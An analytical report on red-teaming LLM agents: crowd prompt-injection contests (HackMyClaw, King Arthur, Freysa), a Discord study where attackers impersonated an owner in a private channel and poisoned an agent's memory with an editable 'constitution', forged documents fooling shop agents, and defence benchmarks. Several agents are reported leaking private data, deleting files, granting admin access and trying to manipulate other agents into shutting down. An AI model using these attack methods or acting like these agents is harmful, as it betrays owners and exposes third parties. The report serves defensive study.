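The size of these effects is unknown. Irarrázaval ran only one agent, so the results can't show how much of its resistance came from the model and how much from the crowd. An organiser could measure this by sending each of many attacks to three copies of the agent: one with an empty memory, one with a note about a security exercise, and one that receives the attack among fifty crude ones.

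### What 6,000 failures are worth

For HackMyClaw's 6,000 failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of:

3 ÷ 6,000 = 0.05%

However, the attempts were not independent, because Fiu's memory connected them and some senders tried many versions of one idea. The skipped emails also should not count as full tests. If the agent dismissed half the emails without fully processing them, only 3,000 attempts remain and the limit doubles to 0.1%.

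An operator would mostly want to know how an unsuspecting agent performs. The agent wrote its memory note near the 500th email, so at most about the first 500 attempts tested it before it had recorded its suspicion. For those attempts alone, the limit is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, which is twelve times as high. Even this is optimistic, because the agent had already started skipping emails at about that time.

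It may also make more sense to count people than emails. If 2,000 people each failed independently, the organiser could be 95% confident that fewer than 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%, of similar people would succeed with similar effort. That allows up to three successful people in another crowd of 2,000.

HackMyClaw senders sent three emails each on average. The LLMail-Inject teams that beat the language-model judge needed an average of 506. The two challenges used different models and defences, but the comparison suggests that most HackMyClaw senders stopped early.

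Unlike LLMail-Inject's website, Fiu also normally gave attackers no feedback. Its owner had told it not to reply without his approval, and replying to everyone would have been too expensive. An attacker who got no reply couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped the email, refused the request or come close to complying. Attackers couldn't learn from each other's wording either, because the public log omitted the text of the emails.

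The ban on replies added a second obstacle. An attacker had to make the agent both disclose the secret and send an email without permission. If an email had an independent 5% chance of achieving each, it would achieve both only 0.25% of the time, and an attacker who achieved only the first would never find out. Many real assistants have the same restriction, so this part of the test was realistic. But the result applies to the whole system, including the restriction, and doesn't show how well the model alone would keep a secret in conversation.

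Irarrázaval says that with unlimited money he would have the agent answer every email. He considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. This is consistent with the SaTML contest, in which longer conversations succeeded more often. He would also test weaker models, since he thinks the strength of Claude Opus 4.6 is probably why nobody succeeded.

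HackMyClaw tested a single scenario, so its result could mean that the newer model is much more secure, or only that this scenario was hard to attack. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the previous model in the series, Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 independent attempts would produce about 30 successes, so Fiu was clearly a harder target than the average scenario in that contest. But no player beat the older model in 24 of the 37 scenarios, and HackMyClaw's task may have resembled one of those.

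Willison thinks the result suggests that developers have made such attacks much harder by training their models against them. He still advises against any deployment in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed. Both conclusions are reasonable. Fiu withstood thousands of casual attacks with very little protection, which would have been surprising a few years earlier, but there is no sign that many people spent long trying to break it.

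### King Arthur

King Arthur was a larger challenge structured much like Freysa. The agent had its own wallet on Solana, a blockchain, and people tried to talk it into releasing its prize money. In March 2026, Stormrae, the company that ran the challenge, announced that 14,959 participants had sent 64,526 prompts. Five participants succeeded and together received more than $28,000 in Solana's currency.

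No independent auditor has confirmed these figures, and Stormrae has a commercial interest in them because it is building a business on such challenges. In its announcement, Stormrae does not name the model, publish the system prompt or explain how it counted participants, so one person with ten accounts could appear as ten people. The payments should be easier to check than the number of participants, since Stormrae says it made them on the public blockchain.

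Stormrae doesn't say whether it repaired the agent after each of the five successes. If it did, the winners may have found five separate weak points; otherwise, the later winners may have copied the first. The company also doesn't say whether the agent remembered earlier conversations, so outsiders can't tell whether King Arthur was a fresh-session target or a shared-state one.

The challenge attracted about six times as many people as the event at DEF CON in 2023, which is why Stormrae calls it a new benchmark for public red-teaming. But it received less than a fifth as many attempts as LLMail-Inject, and Tensor Trust and Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest were larger still.

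The typical participant sent only about four prompts, and the price per prompt was probably low. Stormrae put 70% of all credit purchases into the prize pool. If purchases alone paid for the $28,000 in prizes and nothing was left over, participants spent about $40,000, or 62 cents per prompt. Under Freysa's fee rule, 482 messages cost about $53,000, an average of $110 each. At 62 cents, people can afford to send jokes or half-formed ideas, which add to the number of attempts without testing the agent much.

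### Why the success rates do not form a ranking

The published figures seem to put HackMyClaw's agent first for security, King Arthur second and Freysa last:

| | Freysa | HackMyClaw | King Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and attempts | 1 in 482 | 0 in 6,000 | 5 in 64,526 |
| Attempt success rate | 0.21% | 0% | 0.008% |
| Attempts per person | 2.5 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Cost of an attempt | $10, rising to about $449 | Free | Paid credits, perhaps 62 cents on average |
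| What the attacker needed | A call to the payment tool | The contents of a file, sent by email | Release of prize money |

Chance alone could explain the order of the first two. If HackMyClaw's agent had been as easy to break as King Arthur, with 5 successes per 64,526 independent attempts, 6,000 attempts would have produced 0.46 successes on average, and the probability of seeing none would have been about 63%.

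Freysa's rate is even less certain, because the game stopped at the first success. If each message had a 0.1% chance of winning, about half the observed rate, the game would still have ended within 482 messages 38% of the time.

Even with far more data, the two challenges' success rates would measure different activities. A Freysa player with a few hundred dollars at stake had good reason to test a message on a private copy of the agent before sending it, and could then read the agent's answer. A HackMyClaw sender risked nothing and usually got no reply. Suppose the same person tried 50 ideas in both challenges and one worked. In Freysa, she might test all 50 on her copy and pay to send only the one that worked, for a recorded success rate of 100%. In HackMyClaw, she might send all 50, for a rate of 2%.

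The agents also had different models and tasks. Freysa used a publicly available model from 2024 and had to recognise a misuse of its own payment tool, while Fiu used one of the strongest models of early 2026 and had to keep a file private. Running Freysa on Claude Opus 4.6 would test whether the newer model resists the winning trick, but it would not show what the 195 players would have tried if they had known they faced a stronger model.

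## Small groups testing agents in a shared workspace

Most people who attacked HackMyClaw's agent sent a few emails and got no answer. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported on a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. These researchers had much closer contact with their targets, because they could hold long conversations with the agents and return to them the next day.

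### Six agents on two servers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind HackMyClaw's Fiu. Each agent had a virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account, and files where it kept notes from earlier conversations. It could install programs, rewrite its own operating instructions, and run commands on its machine, in some cases with administrator rights.

Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one server on Discord, a chat platform, and used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Doug and Mira shared another server and used Claude Opus 4.6, which had also powered Fiu.

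Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Owners and non-owners wrote in the same channels, and non-owners could also email an agent or message it privately.

A model has no built-in way to tell these people apart. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that chat formats usually provide a single role for the human user, so software that serves a group has to write each speaker's name into the text. An order from the owner then differs from the same order from a stranger by only a few words. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that assistants often still handle identity, authority and context as if they had one user, even after other people join.

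### Four cases, step by step

The researchers first tested whether the agents would carry out requests from people who didn't own them. A non-owner asked the agents Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files, show their contents and use internet services. The agents did most of this, even when a request had no apparent purpose and didn't benefit the owner.

Another non-owner got more information out of Ash. He rejected each of the agent's suggestions for solving a problem with lost emails, then accused it of breaching privacy, and the agent apologised. He said time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the emails, Ash sent him the text of nine.

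One person did this in one conversation. The attack required a mailbox containing other people's mail, but no memory of earlier conversations.

The second case concerned sensitive information that nobody had marked as secret. The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner and planted emails containing his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number. But the non-owner, who claimed to be working with the owner on an urgent project, also asked for a list of the emails from the past 12 hours, and then for the text and a summary of each. Jarvis supplied them, including the full Social Security and bank account numbers. When he asked it to check for omissions, Jarvis expanded the list from six emails to 18, one of which contained another person's secret.

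Again, a single attacker needed only one conversation. The agent protected the number when he asked for it by name but not when it was part of an email.

The third case, in which a non-owner impersonated Ash's owner, Chris, needed two conversations. The attacker had already asked for information about other users so often that Ash refused to deal with him and referred him to Chris. The attacker then changed his Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused.

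He then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel and accepted him as its owner. It obeyed his orders to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, change its name and give him administrative access.

This attack did not need lasting memory, which might even have prevented it by carrying Ash's earlier suspicions of the attacker into the new channel. One person could carry out the attack, but finding it took more work, since several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed. The group may therefore have found the weak point sooner than one person would have, though a patient attacker working alone could also have thought of opening a private channel.

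The fourth attack did depend on lasting memory. A non-owner persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on a website where the non-owner could edit it. He later added "holidays" on which the agent had to behave in particular ways, and Ash followed these rules when he reminded it to check the date. On one holiday it tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and on another the rules allowed it to send emails without permission. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

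The attack needed more than one conversation, because Ash had to accept a harmless document first and read a harmful version later. But it did not need a second attacker. Others mattered because they could be harmed, and because Ash sent the link to a second agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which exposed Jarvis to the same document.

### When more than one attacker helped

A second person did make a difference in a dispute over privacy. Ash had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash first offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server.

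A second researcher then pointed out that Ash had acknowledged in a separate private conversation that it knew the first researcher, although it claimed to have deleted the record. Ash had changed its files, but the current conversation still contained the name. Its explanation was accurate but sounded evasive, which gave the first researcher another reason to accuse it of lying. The two researchers had noticed different things, and together they put more pressure on Ash. However, one person could have checked both conversations, and Ash had already made most of its concessions.

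Ash's real owner also kept much of his authority during the dispute. Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave, but one message from him made it stay.

Researchers could also reuse each other's discoveries. After the two weeks ended, one researcher posed as Ash's owner using the same method and invented an emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several participants asked about it within minutes. The success of the earlier attack made this one much easier, even though Ash did not need to remember the earlier attack.

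### What the agents refused

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that did not work as planned:

| Attempt | Result | What the attempt required |
|---|---|---|
| Get an agent to broadcast harmful instructions to other agents, using encoded text, an image and false system commands | The agent refused | One person in one conversation, with other agents as the intended victims |
| Get an agent to forge the sender of an email, as a technical challenge | The agent refused, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise | One person in one conversation |
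| Get Jarvis to change a bank account number directly in stored emails | Jarvis refused to bypass the normal email interface | One person, following up on the earlier disclosure |
| Convince Doug and Mira by email that an impostor controlled their owner's accounts | Both refused to believe it | One person and two agents; one agent would have been enough for the test |
| Ask Doug and Mira separately to move a file | Doug refused; Mira complied but later became more cautious | One person; the warning between agents required a shared channel |

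The agents Doug and Mira were right to reject the email claiming that a thief had taken over the owner's Discord account, but their check was weak. They asked the owner to confirm his identity through that same account, where a thief would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both had relied on the same account.

Doug and Mira cooperated more usefully over the file request. After their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the same researcher had approached them both, so it warned Mira, which agreed to refuse such requests in future. An attacker who tries several agents may therefore give them the evidence to recognise the attack, much as the crowd's emails did for Fiu.

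These refusals don't show that the attacks would always fail. The researchers tried each kind only a few times and did not record every failure. Ash resisted several impersonation attempts before one worked.

### Which failures better engineering could fix

Shapira and colleagues distinguish between contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design. Some problems have elements of both. A developer can give an agent a private workspace, for example, but the agent may still post private information in a public channel because it doesn't keep track of who can read what.

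They consider prompt injection fundamental because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. The constitution is a good example, since Ash had a legitimate reason to read it but no reliable way to tell when its contents had become an attack.

They also put the impersonation in this category, which is less convincing. They acknowledge that including the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix the problem on that platform. Software outside the model could also check the ID before allowing anyone to delete files or change administrators. The model might still mistake a stranger for its owner, but the mistake would do less damage. Checking IDs is harder when an agent works across several services that identify people differently.

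Loose permissions probably explain part of the harm in the other cases too. Ash could remove people from the server only because it had permission to. In another test, about ten emails with 10 MB attachments disabled an agent's email server, which a storage limit might have prevented. Shapira and colleagues describe the system as an early prototype and do not claim that its failures cannot be fixed.

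The contrast with Fiu also suggests that configuration matters. Doug and Mira ran commands for strangers, although they used the same model and software as Fiu. Fiu's owner had forbidden it to run commands in response to an email, while the researchers placed no restrictions on their agents' tools. The requests also differed. HackMyClaw's attackers wanted information that was obviously secret, whereas a request to list files can look harmless.

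The study reports at least ten significant security breaches but no failure rates. It can't be used to compare the two models, because the disclosure, impersonation and constitution cases all involved agents running Kimi K2.5, and nobody tried the same attacks with the same effort on the agents running Claude.

### A shopkeeper with many customers

A shopkeeping agent's customers have good reason to talk it into acting against its owner's interests. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the system prompt, which told the agent, named Claudius, to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance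 fell below zero. Staff could talk to it through Slack, the company's internal chat system.

The Decoder reports that they persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price. The shop lost money in this first phase.

If a shop charges everyone the same prices, one person's success in lowering them benefits all the other customers. In a trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, for example, Claudius worked with a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Claudius received an official-looking document, apparently written with AI, stating that the company's board had suspended Seymour's authority to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the decision and everything in the shop became free.

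This was the second time the newsroom's shop had started giving everything away. Customers who had never tried to manipulate Claudius could now take goods without paying, and anyone who wanted the goods to stay free could point to the board's supposed decision. A single person could have forged the document, but goods stayed free after the conversation ended because the agents treated the change as shop policy. Seymour's information about the decision came from Claudius, so the two agents, like Doug and Mira, did not provide independent checks.

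In the second phase of its own trial, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave Claudius software for keeping customer records. An agent named Seymour supervised the business, and another, Clothius, designed and sold merchandise. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London, although Claudius could not yet reliably make a profit on even the most popular items.

Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared, according to a chart caption reproduced in MarketNews' *Project Vend*. Seymour reduced discounts by about 80% and halved the number of giveaways. But it approved eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it refused, so customers could still get money out of the business by asking for those instead.

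The trial doesn't show which change helped most, because Anthropic kept adjusting the system and introduced better models at the same time as the new agents and tools. Profit is also only indirect evidence of security, because a shop with enough profitable sales can be cheated regularly and still make money. Andon Labs nevertheless expanded the project into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

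### The same conversation with and without other people

Neither the researchers on Discord nor the shopkeepers' customers repeated their attacks without other people in the conversation. Simulated users make it possible to compare the same attack with and without others present. Yang and colleagues used simulated users in a set of tests for assistants that serve several people at once, and reported results for 26 models.

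In the first test, between two and ten users gave an assistant instructions. Each user had a stated level of authority, and the assistant had to follow the higher-ranking user if two instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions with 94.2% accuracy when they were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%. The test had no attacker and the assistant had only one turn, so neither persuasion nor a long conversation can explain the errors.

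Job titles could also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and explained that authority depended on who was responsible for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 6.7 percentage points less accurate, while three other models did about as well as before. An attacker who claims an impressive title may have an advantage with some models even if they have been told titles don't matter.

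The second test was closer to red-teaming. An assistant guarded restricted information and had a list of the people allowed to see it. Unauthorised users tried to get the information over up to ten turns by claiming permission, creating urgency or playing a role. Yang and colleagues measured privacy as the share of unauthorised users who obtained nothing, and utility as the share of authorised users who received what they asked for.

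Privacy scores often fell as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7% in the first round and 91.1% in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy overall, but served only 60.4% of authorised users.

Averages over users can hide how often a secret gets out. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, privacy at the end of the conversation averaged 77.8% across users, but at least one unauthorised user had obtained private information in 36.3% of the scenarios.

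Yang and colleagues then repeated the conversations with only one person speaking to the assistant. The attacks, instructions and number of turns stayed the same:

| Model | Privacy, others present | Privacy, attacker alone | Utility, others present | Utility, authorised user alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3% | 89.6% | 97.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 68.1% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
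| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 94.0% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed more when other people were present, but the other three models disclosed less. A test with a single attacker would therefore have overstated Claude Sonnet 4.5's security and understated that of the other three. All four models served authorised users better when nobody else was present.

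Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users help keep the access rules prominent, while attackers make the model refuse legitimate requests. But much of the GPT-5.2 result may simply reflect that the model refused almost everybody more often in a group, which improved privacy and reduced utility. Fiu may have behaved similarly when it began to skip emails.

The comparison covers only four models, and for Qwen3-30B the privacy figures come from less than half of the 216 scenarios. The simulated attackers also followed a script, so they could not, for example, notice a contradiction and use it to apply more pressure, as the researchers did with Ash.

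### Leaks without an attacker

An assistant can also reveal private information in a group when nobody is trying to obtain it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) simulates 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one member of a team of 20. The assistant's memory contains private information about that person, such as a health condition, along with preferences it needs in order to answer. Each conversation ends with a colleague asking an ordinary question about scheduling or workload. The assistant should say, for instance, that the person can't take on extra work, without mentioning the illness.

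The number of possible mistakes grows with the size of the group. With three private facts and 19 colleagues, there are 3 × 19 = 57 combinations of fact and recipient, and a leak occurs if the assistant shares even one fact with the wrong colleague.

Ruzzetti and colleagues gave seven models the same conversations and varied whether the whole group or only the person who asked would see the answer. In both conditions, a note told the model not to share highly sensitive information with the recipients. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information in 9.9% of the one-to-one answers and 23.5% of the group answers. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 14.2% and 26.7%. Six of the seven models leaked more often in the group condition, while Llama 3.1 8B leaked slightly less.

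In contrast to these results, three of the four models tested by Yang and colleagues disclosed less when other people were present. The difference may reflect how the tests were set up. Yang and colleagues gave their assistants an explicit list of authorised users, and the assistants replied to each person separately. In MuPPET, one answer reaches everybody, and the assistant has to work out what is appropriate for all of them. The presence of a group may help a model follow an explicit rule but make it harder to apply an unwritten one.

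Without the note about sensitive information, the leak rate in groups was higher, at 39.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49.0% for GPT-5.5. Strict privacy instructions reduced both rates to just over 9%, but also made the answers less useful. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that used the person's preferences fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. With another defence, which made the model consider the privacy of each piece of information in steps, GPT-5.5 had a leak rate of 12.9% and gave useful answers in 71.9% of cases.

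A language model wrote the conversations and another judged the answers, so the rates may differ in real offices. The results still help explain the leaks. Ruzzetti and colleagues asked the models separately who was in the conversation, who already knew the private information and who ought to know it. The Llama models often failed because they lost track of the participants. The strongest models usually kept track, but in many cases they answered all the questions correctly and still revealed the information in the group conversation.

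## Controlled comparisons of defences and attackers

Researchers can change one condition and keep the rest fixed when the users are simulated. They can also do this with human-written attacks by assigning players to defences at random or replaying the same messages against several systems. They can compare people with automated attackers by giving both the same tasks.

### Gandalf assigns players at random

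Gandalf is a web game run by Lakera, an AI security company. A language model holds a password in its system prompt, and a player who extracts it can move to the next level. The game opened in May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million players have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

Players who reach a hard level have already beaten easier ones, so comparing success rates between levels also means comparing different people. To limit this problem, Lakera ran a randomised version of the game from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications. The applications were a general assistant, a tool that summarised text the player sent, and a chatbot meant to talk only about wizards.

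Each application had six levels:

- A had no defence;
- B had a short instruction that restricted what the model could talk about or do;
- C1 added a program that blocked messages or replies containing certain words;
- C2 instead added a second call to the same model, to check each exchange;
- C3 had a long instruction that described forbidden behaviour in detail;
- D combined the defences from the three C levels.

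Players had to pass A and B first, and then met the three C levels in random order so that no C defence always faced the most practised attackers. The trial collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

Random assignment did not remove every difference between the groups. Level B was slightly harder on one model, so the players who got past it there may have been more skilled. Pfister and colleagues therefore compare only how much difficulty each C defence added to level B. Players could also leave for the classic game, which received about 70% of all prompts even when the website showed everyone the trial first. For three weeks, a long instruction contained a wrong password next to the right one. The researchers believe this made little difference but did not measure it.

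### Counting attackers and ordinary users

Pfister and colleagues treat one player's attempts at one level as a session. They measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of sessions in which the player never obtained the password. If a player succeeds on the fortieth prompt, the session counts as one success, whereas the attempt success rate would also include the 39 failures. But a player who gets bored and quits after two prompts counts as a failed attacker, so a level can appear secure because it is tedious.

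In the general application, 89.3% of players passed level A, 62.4% passed B, 24.4% passed all three C levels and 0.7% passed D. Most players never reached D, and 2.9% of those who played it passed.

For ordinary users, the corresponding measure is the session completion rate, the share of sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so the researchers had to find harmless messages elsewhere. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and wrote 60 borderline ones, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. On GPT-4o-mini, the defences wrongly blocked these shares:

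| Defence | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| B, short instruction | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C1, word filter | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| C2, model as checker | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| C3, long instruction | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| D, all combined | 2.2% | 32.2% |

The combined defence seems to inconvenience users little if they ask general questions but a lot if they often mention passwords, as they might at an IT help desk. The borderline figures are rough because there were so few prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined defence runs from 21% to 46%.

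Defences can also make answers worse without blocking them, which a count of refusals does not measure. With the long instruction in place, models gave noticeably shorter answers to harmless questions, and the content differed more from an undefended model's answers. Pfister and colleagues warn against using their results to rank types of defence, because they had put more work into the long instruction than into the checker.

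### Weighing security against usability

Pfister and colleagues combine the two measures in one score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

Q is security, measured here by the attacker failure rate, and R is usability, measured here by the session completion rate. The operator chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set the weight of usability.

Suppose defence X stops 80% of attackers and leaves 98% of ordinary users undisturbed, while defence Y stops 95% but leaves only 70% undisturbed. If λ is 0.5, X scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.89 and Y scores 0.825. If λ is 0.2, X scores 0.836 and Y scores 0.90. The defences tie when λ is about 0.35. A defence that blocks every message scores 1 − λ, because it has perfect security and no usability.

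An operator can derive λ from costs. Suppose the hotel expects 10 attackers and 10,000 guests a month, loses €2,000 if an attacker gets the password, and loses €5 if the chatbot blocks a guest. The hotel would lose €20,000 if every attacker succeeded and €50,000 if the chatbot blocked every guest, so λ should be 50,000 ÷ 70,000, or about 0.71. With defence X, the hotel loses €4,000 to attackers and €1,000 to blocked guests. With Y, it loses €1,000 to attackers and €15,000 to blocked guests, so it should choose X even though Y stops more attackers.

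### What restrictions and extra layers changed

Narrower applications were harder to attack overall. On GPT-4o-mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels against the general assistant, 1.12 against the wizard chatbot and 1.01 against the summariser. The order was the same on the other two models. But at level D, players beat the narrower applications more often than the general assistant, succeeding 6.3% of the time against the summariser and 6.4% against the wizard chatbot. This may be because only the better players got that far.

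To study layered defences, Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt from each session to all three C defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three, so the defences were catching different attacks. An operator can block a message if any defence flags it, which is the safest rule, or only if all of them do, which disturbs the fewest users. Three defences that each either flag or pass a message can produce eight patterns of results, which allows 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The researchers tried every rule and found that the best one depended on λ and could lie between these two extremes.

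They also tested an adaptive defence, which ends a session after flagging a set number of messages. With a limit of three flags, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the individual defences. It worked because many attackers triggered several flags before they found a message that got through.

How much a defence disrupts ordinary users depends strongly on how often it flags harmless messages. If a user sends 20 harmless messages, the chance of three or more flags is about 0.1% when the defence wrongly flags 1% of such messages, and 79% when it wrongly flags 20%. Pfister and colleagues had no real conversations of this length, so they assembled artificial ones from unrelated prompts. In a real conversation, a user with a question about passwords would probably trigger flags repeatedly.

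A crowd weakens this kind of defence. If the third flag ends a session, one attacker can have only two messages flagged without losing the session, but 100 strangers who share their findings can have 200. So can one person with 100 accounts.

### APort Vault replays the same attacks

Random assignment needs many players for each defence, whereas replay lets a researcher send one collection of attacks to as many systems as the budget allows. Uchibeke replayed the messages from APort Vault, the payment game. The live event ran from March to August 2026, and its 1,128 sessions produced 4,371 usable attacks, almost all of them in one week in March.

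The game offered $500, $1,000 and $5,000 at its three hardest levels, and nobody won the top prize. An authorisation layer, a program placed between the model and the payment tool, compared each requested transfer with a written policy and refused any that broke it. At the top level the policy allowed no payments, so a correctly working layer would refuse every transfer, however persuasive the attacker was. The unclaimed prize is therefore evidence that the layer worked, but it doesn't show that the model was hard to manipulate.

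Uchibeke then sent every attack to 14 models from eight companies, with the layer and without it. He also sent each attack in two forms, once as the attacker's final message alone and once as the full sequence of messages. This required 4,371 × 14 × 2 × 2 = 244,776 runs, of which 225,964 finished. Without the layer, the results were:

| Level | Payments allowed by the policy | Runs in which the model requested a payment | Runs with a forbidden payment |
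|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 10.9% | Not applicable |
| 2 | Three recipients, up to $2,500 | 3.0% | 115 of 41,870, together with level 3 |
| 3 | One recipient, up to $500 | 0.1% | See level 2 |
| 4 | One recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 79.4% | 25 of 34,972 |
| 5 | None | 25.3% | 5,362 of 22,320 |

The request rate at level 4 was high because the operator had instructed the agent to process documented transfers to one approved address, and nearly all the requests named that address. At level 5, the operator instructed the model to call the payment tool and assured it that a guard would intercept the call. The 5,362 payments therefore resulted more from the model following the operator's instructions than from the attackers' skill.

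At levels 2 to 4, models without the layer paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. Models with the layer never did so in 69,297 runs, though they made a permitted payment in 25,370 of them. Some models had incomplete results, so the fairest comparison uses only the 68,970 cases that finished both with and without the layer. Those cases produced 105 forbidden payments without the layer and none with it.

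The zero follows almost directly from the layer's design. A program that checks each recipient against a list will refuse any not on it, unless the code has a fault or an attacker finds a way around the check. Uchibeke acknowledges that such a layer also fails if the operator writes a bad policy. The layer cannot detect when an attacker has talked the agent into paying an approved recipient for no good reason. He did not test ordinary customers, so there is no usability figure for the formula from *Gandalf the Red*.

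### Differences between models and between attackers

All 14 models received the same 1,293 attacks from level 4. The share of final messages that led to a payment request ranged from 71.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 80.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 80.2%. For 809 of the attacks, every model requested a payment. This similarity is unsurprising because the instructions authorised payments of this kind.

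Level 1 allowed payments to anyone, so the model's own caution mattered more. Request rates ranged from 0% to 42.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash made payments in response to 224 of 709 attacks, and Claude Fable 5.1 to 64, when they received only the final messages. GPT-6 Astra made no requests, partly because OpenAI's filter blocked some of the messages before the model received them.

Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient at levels 2 to 4. Uchibeke argues that an operator should not rely on this, because the evidence comes from very few attackers. The 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of 790 sessions, and one session accounts for 67 of them, nearly half.

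Most of the successes also came from one technique. In 103 attempts at level 2, attackers included a forged record suggesting that the agent had already verified the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, these attempts produced 111 of the 113 forbidden payments at that level, across seven of the 14 models. Replaying only their final messages produced one forbidden payment. No single attack at levels 2 to 4 worked on more than five models.

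A live attacker reads each answer before writing the next message, but replayed messages are fixed and may respond to something the new model never wrote. The attackers also wrote for an agent protected by the layer, so they had little reason to refine a method that fooled the model but moved no money. The results therefore probably understate what the same people could do to an unprotected model.

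Uchibeke counted forbidden payments by reading the agent's tool calls, and also asked two language models to judge every transcript. Grok 4.6 recognised 99.1% of the forbidden payments, but Mistral Medium 3.5 recognised only 64.4%. A contest that relied on Mistral's judgements instead of the tool calls would have missed more than a third of the successes.

He has an interest in the result because he founded the company that develops the layer, and he designed, ran and analysed the test himself. He registered his plan in advance and published the runs and the scoring code so that others could check the work. However, he did not carry out a planned comparison of the judges with human reviewers, and the layer he tested was stricter at level 4 than the published version. Outsiders can recount the payments, but the outcome he chose to measure still favours the product, because the test counts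 payments to recipients missing from a list and the layer prevents exactly those payments.

### People against an automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adjusted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

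They also held a contest with more than 500 entrants, ten models and five defences. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated jobs for agents, and players attacked the models with indirect prompt injection. The shortest working prompt on each challenge won $200, and the seven best players shared another $14,600.

Each defence had one task, which players could attack with and without the defence. They did not know which model they faced or that a defence might be present. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, the attempt success rates were:

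| Defence | How it works | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 5.3% | 12.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 10.7% | 21.4% |
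| Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 12.8% | 32.5% |

Attackers succeeded more often against four of the defences than against the undefended version. A filter that only blocks messages is unlikely to have helped them. More likely, players found a working attack on the undefended version and then used it on the defended one, or better players made more of the attempts on the defended one. Unlike Gandalf, the contest did not randomise the order, so these rates cannot measure the effect of a defence.

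The researchers compared the players with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. In the search, a language model proposes changes to an attack, a second model scores the results, and the program builds on the most promising versions. The search could use up to 800 queries for each combination.

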